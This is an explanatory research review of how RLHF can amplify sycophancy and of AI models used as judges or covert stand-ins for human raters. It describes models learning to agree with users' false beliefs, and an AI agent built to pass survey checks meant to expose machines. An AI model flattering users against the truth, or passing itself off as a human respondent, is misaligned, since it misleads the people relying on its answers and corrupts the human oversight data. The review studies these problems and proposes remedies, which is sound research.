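Here β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards highly rated replies. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model agrees with it 30% of the time. Raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one 59% of the time, so the agreeing reply's predicted rating is higher by ln(59/41), or about 0.36. After training, the model will agree 38% of the time if β is 1, and 73% of the time if β is 5. The 59% is the overall figure for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and the preference for agreeing with false claims may be larger or smaller.

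Amplification requires that the model be unsure to begin with. If it agreed with the false belief only 0.1% of the time, the same training would raise this to just 0.6%, even with β at 5. Agreeing replies must also have higher predicted ratings than correcting ones. When β is small, only the average rating matters, but as β grows, a few exceptionally well-rated replies can decide the outcome. For example, suppose every correcting reply scores 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Correcting replies have the higher average, so training with a small β reduces agreement, but with β at 1 the few high-scoring agreeing replies are enough to increase it.

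Gentle training increases agreement only if the log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing reply are positive on average, so a preference for agreement in most comparisons isn't enough. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in each of nine comparisons and 1% of the time in a tenth. They choose it 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so gentle training would reduce agreement. A few flattering replies that nearly everyone rejects can therefore outweigh many that raters mildly prefer.

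These results assume unlimited rating data, a predictor flexible enough to fit the ratings, and training that reaches the ideal solution. Real training has none of these, so Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available predictors. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the predictors gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. Keeping the highest-scoring of several replies made the model's answers more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

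So the predictors favoured truthful answers on most questions, which fits the mixed preference data better than the idea that RLHF always rewards flattery. But the test used no human raters, so it can't show whether the predictors learned their preference for agreement from people.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the predicted rating when a reply agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. To apply it, the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement and has to know which beliefs are false, but raters often can't judge whether a belief is false.

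Changing who rates the replies might be easier. A rater may favour agreement out of politeness, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since that person is most likely to share the mistake. The large preference for agreement with invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits this, because its users vote on replies to their own prompts. But the three datasets also differ in topics, models and instructions. Researchers could test the conjecture by randomly assigning each pair of replies to the person who wrote the prompt or to someone else.

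## AI systems rating in place of people

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often have an AI model judge outputs instead. Some paid raters also secretly ask a chatbot to make their judgements for them. In both cases, the ratings may be poor evidence of how people judge.

### Weaker models as judges of stronger ones

Kenton and colleagues used language models as judges throughout their debate experiments. In the main comparisons, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued the cases, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three less capable models. The study covered nine sets of 128 questions and took about 5 million model calls. A person who spent ten minutes on each question would need 192 hours to judge them all once under one protocol.

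This scale let the researchers vary details that are rarely practical to test with human judges. For example, cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. They also compared open consultancy with open debate. In open debate, one debater argues for the answer it would give itself, and an opponent argues for the other. Judges in open consultancy were about as easily convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they rejected many more wrong answers but also more right ones.

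These results are a good reason to try open debate with human judges, since a lone consultant has no opponent to expose it, whether the judge is a person or a model. People and models also sometimes respond alike. Kenton and colleagues point out that in the study by Khan and colleagues, neither the human nor the AI judges were more accurate when they could question the debaters.

Other results may apply only to AI judges. Asking them to reason before they answered either lowered their accuracy or made no significant difference. When no text was hidden, the weakest judge did better alone than after a debate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training prepared the models to answer questions directly, not to weigh a debate, so a protocol that fails with AI judges might still work with people. Tests with AI judges also can't show how boredom or pay would affect a person. Researchers can use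 a study like this to choose which protocols to test on people, but not to predict how accurate those people will be.

### How closely models match human coders

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared models with people on yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 published political science studies, such as deciding whether a text is about gun control. The three researchers, all PhD students, and 13 models each classified 100 texts per study using the same written instructions. The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, who each classified 20 texts from one study.

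On the 20-text samples, agreement with the three researchers (Krippendorff's alpha) averaged 0.329 for the models and 0.199 for the crowd workers. The models agreed with the researchers more than the crowd workers did in 11 of the 14 studies. But the researchers had written the instructions, with help from GPT-5.5, so unlike the crowd workers, they knew what the instructions were supposed to mean.

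The samples were also unusual, because half of the texts were those on which the models agreed most and half were those on which they disagreed most. When the models split evenly on a text, the average model matches a human label half the time, whichever label the person chose. The two averages therefore don't show how models and crowd workers would compare on ordinary texts.

The random samples of 100 texts give a better idea of how models compare with careful people. The table leaves out the oldest model, Mistral 7B, which did much worse.

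| Krippendorff's alpha | Researchers with each other | Models with researchers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Seven studies where the researchers agreed more | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven studies where the researchers agreed less | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The models agreed with people more on tasks and individual texts where people agreed with each other. In the seven studies with higher agreement, the models matched the third researcher's label about 89% of the time when the other two researchers gave a text the same label, and 66% of the time when those two differed.

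Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and vague rules, and that label quality gives little reason to prefer attentive people to recent models. The results of rewriting one study's instructions support the first point. Agreement among the researchers (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, although they had written the new rules and had already seen the texts. Crowd workers given the new instructions also disagreed less with each other than those given the old ones. This comparison is cleaner because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, but it involved only 22 workers.

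The conclusion applies less well to questions of fact, such as whether a difficult proof is valid, because clearer instructions won't help a rater who can't follow the proof.

### Why agreement doesn't show that an AI judge is right

Human coders make mistakes, so low agreement with their labels can mean that the AI is less accurate than they are or more accurate.

Agreement between models is even weaker evidence, because models learn from similar data and may make the same mistakes. In Mao's astronomy study, the two human readers had a kappa of only 0.17, while two recent models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with each other at 0.60. But each model agreed with the professional readers at only 0.21, slightly less than the older GPT-4.1 did (0.26). A researcher who checked only whether the models agreed would have greatly overestimated how reliable the labels were.

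The two models may misinterpret the labels in the same way, or they may apply the definitions better than the people did. Mao can't tell which because the human labels are too inconsistent to serve as a reference.

Combining several AI judges works better when human ratings are used to set the weight of each. Subasic and colleagues found that single AI judges were unreliable at predicting people's ratings of dialogue. They used human ratings to train a combination of several measures, which improved the correlation with human judgement by about 30%.

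### A judge that reversed the experts' ranking

An AI judge can also rank systems in the wrong order. *Savaal* (Noorbakhsh, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system that writes multiple-choice questions about long documents, and compared it with giving GPT-4o the whole document and asking for questions. Twenty-one people each rated 20 questions about their own PhD dissertation, without being told which method had produced each question. GPT-4o then judged the same 420 questions.

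The dissertation writers judged that 29.0% of the simple method's questions and 11.9% of the new system's did not test understanding. GPT-4o rarely flagged this problem in either set. It rated the quality of the answer options much more harshly than the writers did, and it preferred the opposite method.

| Share of questions with good answer options | Dissertation writers | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|
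| New system | 71.0% | 9.6% |
| Simple method | 61.0% | 19% |

GPT-4o was too lenient on one criterion and too strict on another, so adding the same constant to all its scores wouldn't have fixed the mismatch with the human raters. The researchers had given GPT-4o more detailed criteria than they gave the human raters, and rewriting its instructions didn't bring its scores closer to theirs.

Each dissertation had only one expert, so the study can't show how much two experts would have disagreed. GPT-4o also judged questions it had written itself as part of both methods, and newer models may be better judges. Goldfarb and colleagues report a similar problem with a more recent frontier model, which agreed with experts' ratings of news sources much less than a judge they had built from expert standards did. Their company, Forum AI, has a commercial interest in that result.

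### How to check an AI judge

A sound check of an AI judge starts with several people rating a random sample of outputs without seeing the judge's ratings. With several raters, the researcher can compare how closely the judge agrees with people to how closely people agree with each other on the same outputs. The sample should exclude any outputs used to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge may match human ratings unusually well on those.

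The researcher should then report agreement separately for items on which the people were unanimous and items that divided them. If careful people all reject an output and the AI accepts it, the AI has probably made a mistake. If the people were split, the researcher can learn little about the AI from the disagreement. For items that remain ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are ambiguous and the AI accepts 630 of the other 900. The acceptance rate is then between 63% and 73%, depending on how the researcher counts the ambiguous ones.

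The researcher also needs the judge's false positive rate, which a random sample may not measure well. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a sample of 200 will contain only about ten wrong ones, too few to estimate the rate precisely. The researcher can add more outputs that are known to be wrong, as long as they report those results separately.

It also helps to read the judge's mistakes and count them separately for each system being compared, in case the judge overlooks one system's typical errors.

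Nakamura and colleagues recommend finding difficult items by having people review the texts on which several models disagree. This finds vague rules efficiently but misses mistakes that all the models make. In a small test with subject experts, on the least contested texts, the models agreed with each other 98.6% of the time but with the experts 89.5%. The experts agreed with each other 93.3% of the time, so part of the gap is disagreement among the experts. Still, people should also review a random sample of the texts on which the models agree.

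Mao used another test that needs no human raters. He gave his AI judge each research question with papers retrieved for a different question, so it should almost always have found no follow-up. The judge still found a meaningful follow-up 20% of the time, compared with 74% with the right papers. This test can identify a judge that accepts almost anything on a related topic, but a judge that passes may still miss subtle errors.

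### How many raters secretly use AI

Early estimates of covert use are high. According to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text, and in a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, 34% of participants on Prolific said they used them to answer open-ended questions. Both figures are for writing tasks. Raters who only click "correct" or "incorrect" have less typing to avoid, but they may be just as tempted to ask a chatbot about a hard question.

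Researchers also worry about software that completes a whole study by itself. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent to answer surveys and tested it against common quality checks, including following instructions, logic puzzles, and "reverse shibboleth" questions meant to expose machines. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials. Passing attention checks therefore no longer shows that a person is answering, but the experiment didn't measure how often such agents take part in real studies.

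A newer estimate suggests that AI chatbots rarely answer online surveys in place of people. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a preprint that Prolific funded and helped to write. Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses probably came from older, scripted bots, because they were of poor quality, whereas chatbots that took the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure.

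In a test, the tool correctly classified all 125 surveys that chatbots completed and all 124 that people completed. With samples of that size, it could still wrongly flag up to about 2% of human responses, so the flagged responses from the 12 companies may all have come from people. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers examine the tool. The test also doesn't show how well the tool detects people who consult a chatbot on only a few questions.

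Some of the disagreement comes from treating different problems as one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish between a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that maintains its own account on a platform. They argue that Westwood tested only an agent that was given a link, and that an agent with its own account would also have to get past identity checks and records of earlier behaviour. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

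Their argument is reasonable for fully automatic agents but less reassuring for rating studies, because a person with a genuine account and a good record can pass every identity check and then copy a chatbot's verdict. Accounts can also change hands. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker identification numbers on Facebook. It also describes suspected bots that turned out to be people with poor English who wanted the money.

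### Better agreement, worse majority votes

Raters who secretly use AI can make a study's ratings look better. In the earlier example, five independent raters are each right 75% of the time on every output. If some of them start copying a chatbot that is right 85% of the time, their individual accuracy rises to 85%.

| Raters who copy | Two raters agree | Average rater is right | Majority of five is right |
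|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 62.5% | 75% | 90% |
| Three of five | 77% | 81% | 85% |
| All five | 100% | 85% | 85% |

When three of the five raters copy the chatbot, agreement and individual accuracy both rise, so the raters seem to have improved by the usual checks. But the five ratings now include at most three independent opinions, the chatbot decides every majority vote, and the vote becomes less accurate.

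Raters' secret use of AI can do more damage in an experiment on oversight. Suppose people are right 60% of the time alone and 78% of the time with an AI assistant. If a third of the unaided group secretly uses a similar assistant, that group will score 66%, and the measured benefit will fall from 18 percentage points to 12. If the study tests whether people can catch a model's mistakes, raters who consult the same model may repeat those mistakes, and the researcher will wrongly attribute the errors to human judgement.

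Raters' covert use of a chatbot can also spoil the human sample used to check an AI judge. The chatbot from the table matches an honest rater 67.5% of the time. If that chatbot is the judge and also secretly produced a third of the human labels, its measured match with those labels rises to about 78% without any improvement in its judgments.

### Reducing and detecting covert use

Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, used several bot checks, and accepted only native English speakers with approval rates of at least 95%. These measures make cheating less convenient, but a rater can still photograph the screen. In the two studies that the subject experts also reviewed, crowd workers matched the models only 68% of the time on texts where the models almost always agreed, so most of these workers were probably not copying a model.

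Researchers could build a similar test into a study by including some questions that popular chatbots get wrong in the same way. A rater who gives the chatbots' wrong answer to most of these questions has probably used a chatbot. People may also make the same mistakes on their own, so the researchers would first need to measure how often raters give those answers in a supervised room without AI. They would also have to replace the questions as chatbots improve.

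It also helps to tell raters plainly whether they may use AI, and to ask them afterwards whether they did, with a promise that the answer won't affect their pay, though some will still lie. For a study that depends on unaided human judgement, the safest approach is to supervise at least some raters and compare their accuracy and mistakes with those of the online group.
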